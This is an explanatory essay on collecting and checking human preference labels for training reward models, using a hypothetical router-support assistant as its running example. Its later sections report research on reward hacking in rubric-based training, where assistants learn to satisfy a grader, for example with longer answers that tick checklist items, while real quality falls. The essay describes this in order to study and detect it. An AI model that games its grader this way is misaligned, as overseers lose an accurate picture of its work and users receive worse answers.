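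Annotators who get help from a model may start to adopt its opinions. Tamber and colleagues tried to prevent this by hiding their AI analysis until annotators had submitted their labels, their preference and a written explanation. The analysis listed the information in each response and what appeared in only one of them. The model wasn't asked to judge which response was better. Annotators could then revise their answers, and were encouraged to disagree with the analysis. In one example, an assistant emailed a school about a boy's eye test, and the analysis noted that only one response copied in the school nurse, a detail that is easy to miss in two long emails.

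The router company can do the same. Its annotators still can't ask a chatbot which answer is better, but after they commit to a judgement, they see a list of differences, such as "Only Response A tells the customer to hold the reset button." They can then revise their judgement, and the company saves both versions. If most of the changes favour the longer answer, the list may be drawing attention to quantity instead of substance.

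Tamber and colleagues also built simpler checks into the page. It warned annotators who preferred the only response they had marked as leaking, or who tried to save an item within 90 seconds. Annotators could override these warnings, which matters because a quick or unusual judgement may be correct. The team improved the page through practice runs and three trials with five annotators each.

### Pay and time

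Careful checking takes time, and annotators may not be paid for it. The Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, written with the advocacy group TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 US data workers and 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for.

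Workers also complained about unclear evaluation metrics and unpaid training. The union campaigns for these workers, and the survey covers many kinds of data work, so the percentages may not apply to preference annotation. But the problems workers described would undermine any rubric that depends on checking.

Suppose a vendor pays $0.75 per pair, which is $15 an hour if each pair takes three minutes. An annotator who spends six minutes checking every claim against the manual earns $7.50 an hour, while one who picks the friendlier answer after a minute earns $45, so the vendor is rewarding people for following their own taste. The router company can avoid this by timing careful annotators during the pilot and paying by the hour, including for time spent on training and reading new rulings. It should also tell annotators which gold items they got wrong and let them appeal, since some gold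 answers will be mistaken.

### Two vendors with different habits

Vendors can produce different labels even with the same scale and largely the same guidelines. For HelpSteer3, Scale AI supplied the annotators for general, scientific and coding questions, and a company called Translated supplied those for questions in other languages. Wang and colleagues found that Scale AI's labels clustered around "better" for one response or the other, whereas Translated's clustered around a tie.

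They suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. Another possibility is that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the responses differed less. Those prompts came from an older collection called ShareGPT, as did the prompts in HelpSteer2, whose preferences also clustered near zero. But the coding prompts came from ShareGPT too, and Scale AI's labels for them were as decisive as its other labels. So the source of the prompts can't be the whole explanation, though coding answers may differ more clearly in quality.

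If one vendor's annotators tend to report weaker preferences than another's, the difference matters when a team multiplies the training loss by preference strength, as NVIDIA did with HelpSteer2's comparisons. Questions sent to the more cautious vendor would then have less influence on the reward model, even if its annotators were equally accurate. A company that uses two vendors can test for this by giving both the same few hundred pairs before dividing the work.

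## Testing whether the labels are reliable and measure the objective

The router company needs to know how many of its labels are right. Most teams measure agreement between annotators, but this can be used to estimate accuracy only under strong assumptions.

### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose each pair has one right answer, every annotator finds it with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

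agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a, and taking the solution above one half, gives:

a = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, report that experts comparing research reports agreed 71.4% of the time. If each comparison has one right answer and the experts made errors independently and at the same rate, each expert was right about 83% of the time, and the majority of three experts about 92% of the time. Under these assumptions, 71.4% is not the "practical upper bound" the researchers call it for models trained on their labels, because a model that always found the right answer would match the majority label about 92% of the time.

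The 83% estimate is also correct only if all pairs are equally hard. If the experts were always right on 43% of pairs and guessed at random on the rest, they would still agree 71.4% of the time, but their accuracy would also be only 71.4%. As long as annotators do no worse than chance on any pair, their true accuracy is between 71.4% and 83%.

A shared bias breaks that condition. The equation has a second solution, 17%, because annotators who are wrong 83% of the time agree as often as those who are right 83% of the time. Suppose that in one router pair out of five, the friendlier response contains an invented step, and each annotator picks that response 90% of the time. On all other pairs, each annotator is right 90% of the time. Agreement is 82% on both kinds of pair, so the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. Their true accuracy is 74%, and most of their mistakes are on the pairs with an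 invented step, which could make customers lose their settings.

Strict rules can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell how UCLA researchers focused on high agreement when classifying television violence. The researchers achieved it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

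### How selection raises agreement

If five people answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins, at least three will give the same answer. A team that keeps only those three answers will measure perfect agreement, even though the labels contain no information.

NVIDIA's filter for HelpSteer3 has a similar effect. It keeps the three closest scores for each pair of responses and drops the pair if those three span more than two points. The scale runs from −3 to +3 without a zero, so at least three of any five scores must favour the same response, and three scores on the same side can't span more than two points. The filter therefore never drops a pair that has five scores, however much the annotators disagree. If five people chose their scores at random, the three closest would have a weighted kappa above 0.8.

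Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890 after this step. It was 0.894 to 0.897 for general, scientific and coding questions, and 0.857 for questions in other languages. Kappa may be lower for other languages partly because those scores clustered near a tie, and kappa tends to fall when scores vary less.

HelpSteer3's labels do contain signal, since reward models trained on them did well on outside benchmarks, which random labels couldn't have taught them to do. Wang and colleagues credit the high kappa to strict recruitment and quality control, along with the filtering. But the kappa alone is weak evidence, because random labels could come close to it. The share of pairs dropped would be better evidence, since the rule would drop 72% of pairs if each had only three random scores.

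*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) reports a similar increase in agreement. Thirty-three graduate students compared 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data, and weighted kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72 when the researchers left out the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements. They describe the remaining data as high quality, but removing disagreements was bound to raise agreement.

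A team can avoid the problem by measuring agreement before it removes anything. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) did this and still found a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for six of its eight indicators. The router company can also have another annotator label a random sample of all its pairs, including those it dropped. That person's labels played no part in choosing which pairs to keep, so if the kept labels were random, the new labels would match them no more often than chance.

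### Checking annotators against themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues propose four tests of whether an annotator's answers are consistent:

| Test | For the router assistant | What inconsistent answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat an item | Show the orange-light pair again a week later | The annotator has no stable view |
| Reword it | Change the customer's message to "Orange light, no internet, help" and keep the two responses | The annotator is improvising, guided by the wording |
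| Swap the order | Show Response B first | The annotator settles for the first acceptable answer, or judges the second against the first |
| Compare related items | Use invented steps in answers about two different faults | The annotator has no settled position on invented steps |

For the first three tests, the measure is the share of items on which the annotator gives the same answer twice:

consistency = items with the same answer / items tested twice

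Someone guessing between two options would score about 0.5. On a 100-point scale, few people give exactly the same score twice, so a team can count scores within 15 points of each other as the same. For related items, the team measures the correlation between the annotator's answers.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% of items as a cheap start, but a few repeats give only a rough estimate of one annotator's consistency. An annotator whose true consistency is 80% would score 70% or less on 20 repeated items about a fifth of the time, so the company should wait for more repeats before it removes anyone.

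The researchers tried the first two tests on PRISM and on PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, by looking for people who had scored nearly the same material more than once. They counted a difference of at least 15 points out of 100 as inconsistent:

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs of items scored inconsistently | 136 (19.9%) | 14 (100%) |
| Annotators with at least one inconsistency | 103 (26.6%) | 91 (91%) |
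| Average difference in those cases | 34.0 points | 41.6 points |

The PluriHarms column exaggerates the problem because the researchers used a looser definition of "similar" there, and some of the requests differed in harm. They then examined seven pairs more closely. In three pairs, the two requests had the same meaning, and annotators' two ratings were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the other four pairs, one request was clearly worse, and annotators rated the milder one as more harmful by over 15 points 7.9% of the time.

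The less consistent half of annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, which helps explain why removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed some verdicts on harm. Annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a company can't use these traits to screen for consistency and has to run the tests.

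All four tests compare each annotator only with themselves, so they miss anyone who misreads a criterion the same way every time. For example, when judging actionability, one annotator may accept "contact your provider" as advice for when the steps fail, while another expects a phone number.

The company can test for such differences with pairs that the two readings would order differently. For example, one response could give every step and end with "contact your provider", while the other could give one vague step but include the provider's number. If the same annotators keep choosing the second kind of response, they probably read the criterion differently from the others, and the company can ask them to explain it in their own words. If all the annotators share the wrong reading, they won't disagree, so the company needs to compare the labels with something other than annotators' opinions.

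### Pairs with a known difference

The company can build pairs of responses in which it knows exactly what differs. The simplest pairs, such as Response B and a copy of it with bold text, differ only in a surface trait. Annotators who follow the rubric should mark these as equally good.

The company can also combine a trait with a real fault. Suppose it makes 200 pairs in which one response has an invented step. The faithful response is longer in half of them and shorter in the other half. Annotators choose the faithful response 94% of the time when it is longer and 78% of the time when it is shorter. In the units of the Bradley-Terry formula, with f for the effect of fidelity and l for the effect of length:

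σ(f + l) = 0.94

σ(f − l) = 0.78

The solution is f = 2.0 and l = 0.7. Fidelity matters more than length, but annotators aren't following the instruction to ignore length. They would choose the longer of two equally faithful responses about 68% of the time.

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics with overall preferences. They had a model write legal work at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged it. When the lawyers compared two pieces directly, they chose the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored each piece with a checklist that legal experts had written for the task, the piece intended to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Scoring with the checklists also took more than twice as long.

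This challenges the case for rubrics, but length explains part of it. The better work was usually longer, so the researchers rewrote the weaker pieces to reverse the difference in length and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Some of that may be legitimate, since thorough legal work tends to be long.

The checklists may also have covered the wrong things. The researchers had varied qualities such as depth and nuance, but work of different quality earned the same points on about three quarters of the individual checks. A rubric based on known failures might do better, but the study shows that even experts can write criteria that miss what other experts notice, so the router company has good reason to keep its annotators' overall comparisons.

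### Regressing labels on criteria and traits

The company can also use its ordinary labels to estimate what annotators respond to:

P(A chosen) = σ(b₁ × fidelity + b₂ × actionability + b₃ × tone + c₁ × length + c₂ × bold text)

Each term is Response A's value minus Response B's. If annotators follow the rubric, the b coefficients should be clearly positive and the c coefficients close to zero.

Someone other than the annotators should score the criteria. Because of the halo effect, an annotator who likes a long answer may also score it as more faithful, and the regression would then attribute the effect of length to fidelity. A positive coefficient for length doesn't prove bias, since longer answers may be more complete in ways that the actionability score misses.

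Balepur and colleagues ran this kind of test twice, on people's preferences between step-by-step plans and on how much the plans helped. Five simple features, including the number of steps and how many words a plan shared with the question, explained 12% to 14% of the variation in preferences. They explained none of the variation in helpfulness for maths questions and about 5% for trivia. The router company should worry most about traits that predict its labels but not whether customers get back online.

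### Expert checks and customer outcomes

To check whether the labels measure the objective, the support engineer can judge a random sample of pairs without seeing the annotators' labels. If the engineer agrees with 85% of 200 labels, the agreement rate for the whole dataset is probably between 80% and 90%.

The sample sent to experts should include pairs on which the annotators were unanimous, because annotators who share a bias make the same mistakes. Teams usually send only the disputed pairs, which leaves these mistakes unchecked. In the earlier example, where annotators favoured an invented step in one pair out of five, about a fifth of the unanimous labels from three annotators would be wrong.

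The engineer finds every step easy, so the company needs to test actionability with customers. It can randomly send some customers the response that annotators preferred and others the one they rejected, then count how many in each group come back with the same problem within a day. It should use only pairs in which both responses are faithful to the manual, because no customer should receive Response A's reset step. It also needs to follow up with some of the customers who don't come back, in case they gave up.

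Such a test needs many customers. If 20% return after the rejected responses and 16% after the preferred ones, the company needs about 1,450 customers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company can therefore use the test to check whether the labels as a whole favour more useful answers, but not whether any single label is right.

Outcomes can mislead when they depend largely on something other than the quality of the work being judged. Yang and colleagues decided against judging legal briefs by who won the case, because a strong brief can lose on bad facts. Similarly, even a good answer from the assistant can't fix a fault caused by a damaged cable in the street. But if the company assigns responses at random, the two groups of customers should have about the same share of such faults.

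Replacing customers with a model would be cheaper but probably not accurate enough. When Balepur and colleagues tested models as substitutes for people, GPT-4o chose the plan that helped people more in 58.7% of maths pairs and 56.3% of trivia pairs, and six reward models scored between 51% and 60%. Having a GPT-4o agent carry out the plans worked slightly better for trivia, at 62.7%.

### Whether disagreement is error or information

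NVIDIA drops pairs on which annotators strongly disagree because it considers them too subjective or suspects that annotators missed something. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that most disagreement reflects people's tastes or ambiguous prompts, and that treating it as noise keeps the reward model from learning this.

They studied the individual labels behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including labels that NVIDIA had filtered out. Leaving out pairs on which everyone's preference was slight or absent, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Weighted kappa was 0.268 and 0.389. The researchers then sorted samples of these disagreements into ten causes, and one disagreement could have several:

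| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Task** | | |
| The prompt has more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| **Style** | | |
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in a poem | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| **Refusals** | | |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusing or complying | 5% | 4% |
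| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| **Errors** | | |
| Mistakes in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers inferred the causes from the responses, and three of them agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58). Still, the table shows that very different problems can lead to disagreement.

Length and format are among the most common causes of disagreement in both datasets. For a general assistant, a disagreement about length may reflect a real difference between users. The router company has told its annotators to ignore length in itself, so an annotator who disagrees with another because they like long answers has made a mistake.

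When two annotators disagree about an ambiguous prompt, both may be right. If a customer writes only "it's not working", one annotator may assume the Wi-Fi is down and another that the router is dead. Better annotator training won't reveal what the customer meant, and the disagreement suggests the assistant should have asked.

Ambiguity of this kind is common in general data. In *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), three annotators classified 150 examples from six datasets and judged by majority vote that 106 of the prompts had more than one right answer. The formula for converting agreement into accuracy doesn't apply to such prompts.

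If only one annotator notices a mistake in a response, dropping the pair or following the majority discards the correct label. Removing annotators who often disagree with the others may also remove that careful annotator.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of finding careless or dishonest annotators from their labels. They used two datasets in which the original researchers had identified such annotators. One method removed the annotators whose labels had the lowest average kappa with everyone else's.

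The filtering methods helped only slightly, when they removed 2% to 4% of annotators, and on one dataset they never did better than removing nobody. Beyond about 5%, they increasingly removed honest people with unusual opinions. Most of the bad annotators were hard to tell apart from the rest, and those who stood out tended to repeat the same answer rather than answer at random. Someone who always clicks the most common answer can agree with colleagues quite well. The tasks were matters of opinion, so honest disagreement was more common than it should be when annotators consult a manual. Even with a manual, the same filters could miss an annotator who always picks the longer response.

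Disagreement also depends on how a team asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people judge the same responses one at a time and side by side. Only about a quarter of the items they disagreed on in one format were also disputed in the other. With two annotators per item, much of this difference could be chance, but it is another reason not to discard a pair as too ambiguous after one round of labels.

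Kraus and Kroll hold that how to treat disagreement depends on the task, much as Röttger and colleagues hold that it depends on the guidelines. Kraus and Kroll distinguish questions of fact, such as a word count, from questions of personal belief. They place a third kind in between, which guidelines can mostly define but which still leaves some reasonable disagreement.

The router company can apply this to each criterion separately. If annotators disagree about whether a response adds a step that isn't in the manual, there is one right answer, so the engineer corrects the label. If they disagree about whether a customer could follow a step, the answer depends partly on how "could follow" is defined, so the company first checks the rubric's wording. If annotators still disagree, the company tries the step on customers.

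Tone leaves the most room for honest disagreement. The company still sets the standard, but if annotators who understand it disagree about whether "Let's get this sorted" sounds friendly or impatient, customers may too. In such cases, the company could use a method from Padmakumar and colleagues, who asked each annotator how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, then averaged the replies. The company could tell from an average of six out of ten that the preference is weak, which it couldn't tell from a majority vote.

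## Effects on the reward model and the trained assistant

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are a good place to look for the effect of better labels because NVIDIA published both the labels and the results of training on them. Wang and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, on each of the first two datasets and tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench. The model trained on HelpSteer (2023) scored 66.1, and the one trained on HelpSteer2 (2024) scored 88.8.

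The rubric can't explain much of that difference, because it hardly changed. Both datasets use the same five criteria, and the team based HelpSteer2's guidelines mainly on the earlier ones, adding rulings on edge cases. Many other things did change:

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Business tasks with documents, such as summarising | Mostly from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared |
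| Responses | Four per prompt, all from one model | Two per prompt, from several models and some human writers |
| Average length of a response | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |
| Annotators per response | One | At least three |
| Size of the annotator pool | 200 | About 1,000 |

NVIDIA and its vendor also discarded about half of HelpSteer2's annotations. Any of these changes could have raised the score. The gains were mostly on safety tasks (from 56.8 to 92.8) and reasoning tasks (from 54.9 to 90.7), which HelpSteer's business prompts probably covered poorly. The score fell slightly on ordinary chat, from 93.3 to 91.3, and on a group of older preference datasets that the team reported separately, from 67.7 to 66.5.

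The labels themselves also looked less biased. The correlation between a response's verbosity and its helpfulness fell from 0.26 in HelpSteer to 0.06 in HelpSteer2. Wang and colleagues conclude that verbosity influenced the annotators less. But HelpSteer's responses were short, so longer ones may have been more complete. In the French voting data, extra length was also associated with much higher odds of winning among short answers than among long ones. The correlation could therefore have fallen even if annotators judged responses the same way.

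There is better evidence that a small, careful dataset can beat a large one. Anthropic's early preference dataset has roughly ten times as many pairs as HelpSteer2, but the same Llama model scored only 73.9 after training on it. Here too, the two datasets had different prompts and responses.

RewardBench has since lost much of its value as a test. When Wang and colleagues released HelpSteer3-Preference in 2025, they noted that the best reward models already scored above 95% and that formatting revealed some of the answers. In maths problems, the correct response put its result in a box and the incorrect one put it after the heading "# Answer", so a reward model could score well by detecting the box. The team instead used RM-Bench and JudgeBench, where its best reward models scored 82.4% and 73.7%, about ten points more than earlier ones. HelpSteer3-Preference has over four times as many pairs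 as the previous set and uses specialist annotators for some subjects, so these results don't isolate the rubric's effect either.

Those scores are from early 2025 and are a poor guide to how good reward models are in late 2026. A growing number of projects now have a language model score each response against a rubric instead of using a reward model trained on labels.

### A comparison with the prompts held fixed

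A higher benchmark score for the reward model doesn't guarantee a better assistant. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from a reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench with labels from an ordinary language model that scored 84.0. The assistant trained on the ordinary model's labels scored 1.4 points higher on average.

The same study tested how much the annotator's instructions matter, with a language model as the annotator. The model scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 9, under six different sets of instructions. The researchers turned each set of scores into the same number of preference pairs and trained the same small assistant on them, using direct preference optimisation. These are the assistant's average scores on five benchmarks:

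| Instructions to the model annotator | Assistant's score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 34.0 |
| Score one response at a time, without guidelines | 43.5 |
| Score two responses together, without guidelines | 41.5 |
| Two together, with an explanation | 41.8 |
| Two together, with general guidelines | 41.3 |
| Two together, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.2 |
| Two together, with detailed guidelines for the task and an explanation | 40.3 |

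The simplest instructions performed best, and the most detailed performed worst, 3.1 points lower. Most of that gap comes from judging two responses together. Replacing general guidelines with detailed ones lowered performance by 0.9 points, and adding general guidelines to the plain version lowered it by 0.2, which may be noise. The researchers suggest that detailed checklists narrowed what the model evaluated.

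This is a fairer test than the HelpSteer comparison, though still imperfect. The prompts were the same, but the scores determined which responses became pairs, so the six assistants may have trained on different pairs. A language model wrote the detailed guidelines, and model-written rubrics did much worse than human-written ones in RubricBench. The benchmarks also measure general ability. A model annotator can already recognize a good general answer reasonably well, but it lacks product-specific facts, such as that a long press on a particular router's reset button erases the settings. The result is a good reason not to give a model annotator a long, generic checklist, but it is much weaker evidence about people working from a rubric based on a product's known failures.

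He and colleagues also found that choosing the data well can matter more than how the annotator scores it. Their changes raised the assistant's average by 5.3 points. Simpler scoring contributed 1.8 points, better prompts 1.1 and better pairs of responses 2.5. The best pairs had two good responses with a moderate difference in score. This finding makes it even harder to credit annotation for the improvement from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2, because NVIDIA also changed the prompts and responses.

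A direct test would have similar people label the same pairs with and without a rubric, then train one assistant on each set of labels. No such test seems to have been published. The closest with human annotators is probably Skywork AI's comparison of labelling with and without help, but the two sets of pairs were only similar, and the help included search engines and language models as well as guidelines.

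The router company could run the missing trial on its own data. It would need to compare the assistants once with equal numbers of labels and once with equal spending, because applying a rubric takes longer. If a rubric label costs twice as much as a quick one, the company has to find out whether 5,000 rubric labels train a better assistant than 10,000 quick ones. It should judge both assistants by how many customers come back with the same problem, since a test based on the rubric would favour the assistant trained with it.

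### Rubrics learned from preference labels

People can often tell which response is better without being able to write down why. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* did better with direct comparisons than with experts' checklists. Some researchers therefore collect preferences first and have a model infer the rubric from them.

Lv and colleagues used experts' preferences between long research reports to train a model to write a weighted rubric for each research question. Sixteen experts, each with at least a master's degree, compared 5,651 pairs of reports, with three experts judging each pair. During training, another model scored both reports in a pair with the new rubric. The rubric-writing model received a reward of +1 if the report the experts preferred scored higher and −1 if it didn't. It also received some reward for rubrics that a model judged relevant and thorough, and lost a point for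 breaking the required format.

The researchers tested the rubrics on pairs they had held back. They then used each kind of rubric to train the same research assistant and scored its reports on a benchmark of 100 questions:

| Rubrics used in training | Agreement with the experts' choices | Research assistant's score |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric training | Not applicable | 41.8 |
| One general rubric written by people | 49% | 42.9 |
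| Rubrics written by GPT-5 for each question | 61% | 43.4 |
| Rubrics from a model that imitates GPT-5's | 60% | 43.4 |
| Rubrics from the model trained on experts' preferences | 66% | 49.3 |

Only the rubric differs between the last four rows, so this is one of the clearer tests of how a rubric affects a trained system. The learned rubrics improved the assistant by 7.5 points, while GPT-5's rubrics improved it by 1.6. But models judged the final reports, and only on comprehensiveness, depth, readability and how well they followed instructions. An assistant could improve on all four while getting more facts wrong.

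The general rubric agreed with the experts no more often than chance, but the pairs were unusually hard for it. Before the experts saw the reports, the researchers had removed those with obvious factual errors, muddled citations or weak reasoning, which a general rubric might have caught, and kept the best two for each question. The router company's pairs include answers with invented steps, so they contain more faults that its general criteria could catch.

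*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a method for learning one rubric per task for judging generated images. A model writes an explanation of why people preferred one image to another, checks that the explanation leads to the same choice, and merges the explanations that pass into the rubric. Giving the rubric to image-judging models raised their agreement with people by 1.7 to 6.3 percentage points.

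Learned rubrics have the same weakness as the labels they come from. If the router company's annotators preferred Response A for its warmth, a model trained to explain their choices would put warmth in the rubric, where it would look like a deliberate standard. The method suits companies that trust their annotators' choices more than their explanations. It can also help a company audit its annotators. If a rubric learned from the router labels gave most of its weight to reassurance, the company would know that annotators weren't following the written rubric.

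### When a model applies the rubric during training

A company can skip preference labels and have a language model score the assistant's responses against a rubric during training. Over thousands of scored responses, the assistant can learn to score well without improving. A reward model trained on preference labels from an incomplete rubric can also learn to ignore the faults that the rubric leaves out.

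Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of reward hacking. The grader may give credit for something the response doesn't do, or the rubric may leave out something that matters. To measure the first problem, the team at Scale AI trained a small model on medical and science questions and had three stronger models, from different companies, check the grader's decisions. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met but all three stronger models rejected.

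With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. On a separate medical benchmark, the assistant trained with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The assistant trained with the stronger grader was still improving at the end.

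Both graders made similar kinds of mistakes, which anyone writing a checklist can try to prevent:

| Grader's mistake | Share of cases | How it could happen with the router |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36% | The check asks for unplugging the router and a 30-second wait, and the response mentions only unplugging |
| Assuming something the response never states | 35% | The check asks for advice to call the provider, and the response says "most faults clear by themselves" |
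| Accepting something vaguer or merely related | 29% | The check asks about the cable in the WAN port, and the response says "look at your connections" |

The router company can split the first check in two and have the grader quote the words that satisfy each part. Its annotators already have to quote the supporting words when they mark a claim as supported.

Having three strong models check every decision is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They let the assistant answer with the rubric in view, then calculated how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In training with the weaker grader, this likelihood stopped improving at about the time the stronger models' scores peaked. The weaker grader's scores kept rising almost to the end of training, so a company that watched only those scores would have kept training past the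 peak.

A better grader doesn't solve the second problem. Even with GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, models that judged by the rubric preferred the trained assistant, while models that judged without one preferred the assistant as it was before training. The trained assistant had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria for whether something is present, but its factual correctness, relevance, conciseness and overall quality had fallen. The researchers link these declines to longer answers that make more claims, although their evidence is only a correlation.

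This could easily happen with the router checks. An assistant that pasted half the manual into every answer would pass the checks for the cable, the restart and the call to the provider. It would fail only the check against added steps, and only if the grader noticed that most of the pasted steps were for other faults.

The effect differs between subjects. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on a weighted sum made medical answers less appropriate. Two models also compared answers from before and after training without seeing any rubric. In medicine, they preferred the answers from before training 66% and 94% of the time. In writing, both almost always preferred the answers from after training. In science, one model preferred the answers from before training 1% of the time and the other 90%, so a claim that "overall quality" rose or fell can depend on which model judges the answers.

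Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some qualities can get worse even when the rubric includes them. In their experiments, the scores for certain qualities steadily fell as the total score rose, because the model favoured the qualities that more criteria covered. If the router company wrote ten checks for actionability and one for tone, its assistant could raise its total score by becoming thorough but curt. To address this, Xia and colleagues compare responses on each quality separately before combining the results. They also use overall preferences to find qualities the rubric omits, which is another reason for the router company to keep its annotators' overall comparisons.

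Researchers have proposed several other defences. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes randomly leaving out some criteria during training so that the assistant can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues for repairing faults in the rubric before training, because changing the training method doesn't fix them. The medical study added failure clauses, which cancel the credit for a whole group of criteria if, for example, the answer delays urgent care. Before that change, an answer lost no credit for recommending a needless, risky test. Even with the clauses, the trained model's answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's (36.8 compared with 54.1).

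Developers still need to check for gaming. *Rubric Dropout* graded responses to unfamiliar prompts every 20 training steps, once with the grader used in training and once with a stronger model from another family. It treated a widening gap between the two scores as a sign of gaming. But both graders used the rubric, so this check can miss a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. The router company would also need its support engineer to read some answers without the checklist.

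### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

Models that judge without a rubric also have biases. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tested this at Meta by removing a section from published computer science papers and having a model write a replacement of similar length. Judges that compared the two versions without a rubric preferred the model's text over the original 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which models wrote and judged.

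A standard rubric made this worse. When GPT-5.6 wrote criteria for each missing section, the model's text scored higher than the expert's every time. The criteria mostly listed claims, methods and results that the section should mention, so text that summarised the whole paper scored well and the experts lost points for what they had deliberately left out.

The researchers' solution starts from the assumption that the published text is better. A model repeatedly revises the instructions for writing rubrics until the originals score higher than the model's versions. On five papers held back for testing, the originals went from 4.2 points behind to 2.8 points ahead. The revised criteria reward careful selection and keeping to the section's purpose. Li and colleagues then trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on the new rubrics, looked for remaining differences from the human text, and wrote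 further rubrics to capture them. In the results below, the human originals score 10:

| Version of the model | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first rubrics | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first and second | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first round, the model beat the human authors on the rubrics it had trained on and got much worse on the second set. A team with only the first set would have seen only improvement. The third set was not used in training, so the rise from 8.4 to 9.6 is the best evidence in the table that the writing improved.

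The human evidence is limited to 38 judgements, all by people who had worked on the method. The researchers compared sections of their own papers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred the trained model's 16 times and the untrained model's twice. For story continuations, they preferred the trained model's by 19 to 1. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that the Meta researcher Jason Weston nevertheless announced the work in September by claiming "we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". The October paper is more careful and calls the human studies small and preliminary.

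Neither study asked readers to compare the models' text with the originals, so it is still an assumption that the judges were wrong to prefer the models' text. Scores on the learned rubrics give it some indirect support. Human sections scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's when they came from high-quality papers, but only 0.37 higher when they came from low-quality ones. If the rubrics only measured whether a human wrote the text, the quality of the paper should have made less difference.

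The method also worked less well on sections of Wikipedia articles, where training raised the Qwen model's score from 2.7 to 4.0, far below GPT-5.6's 8.9. Li and colleagues think the model that graded the training responses was too weak for this task.

The router company can use the test without the training. It can take answers from its best support staff, have the assistant answer the same customers, and score both sets with the rubric. If the assistant wins nearly every time, the company should read the pairs before trusting the result, because the rubric may reward coverage that customers don't need.

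Even with the improved rubrics, scores did not reflect an obvious change in style. The story model's average sentence grew from 13 words to 27 during training, while the human authors averaged 17. When the researchers added a simple program that rewarded human-like sentence lengths, punctuation and paragraphing, the average fell to 20 words. The rubric score was 8.2 with or without that program.
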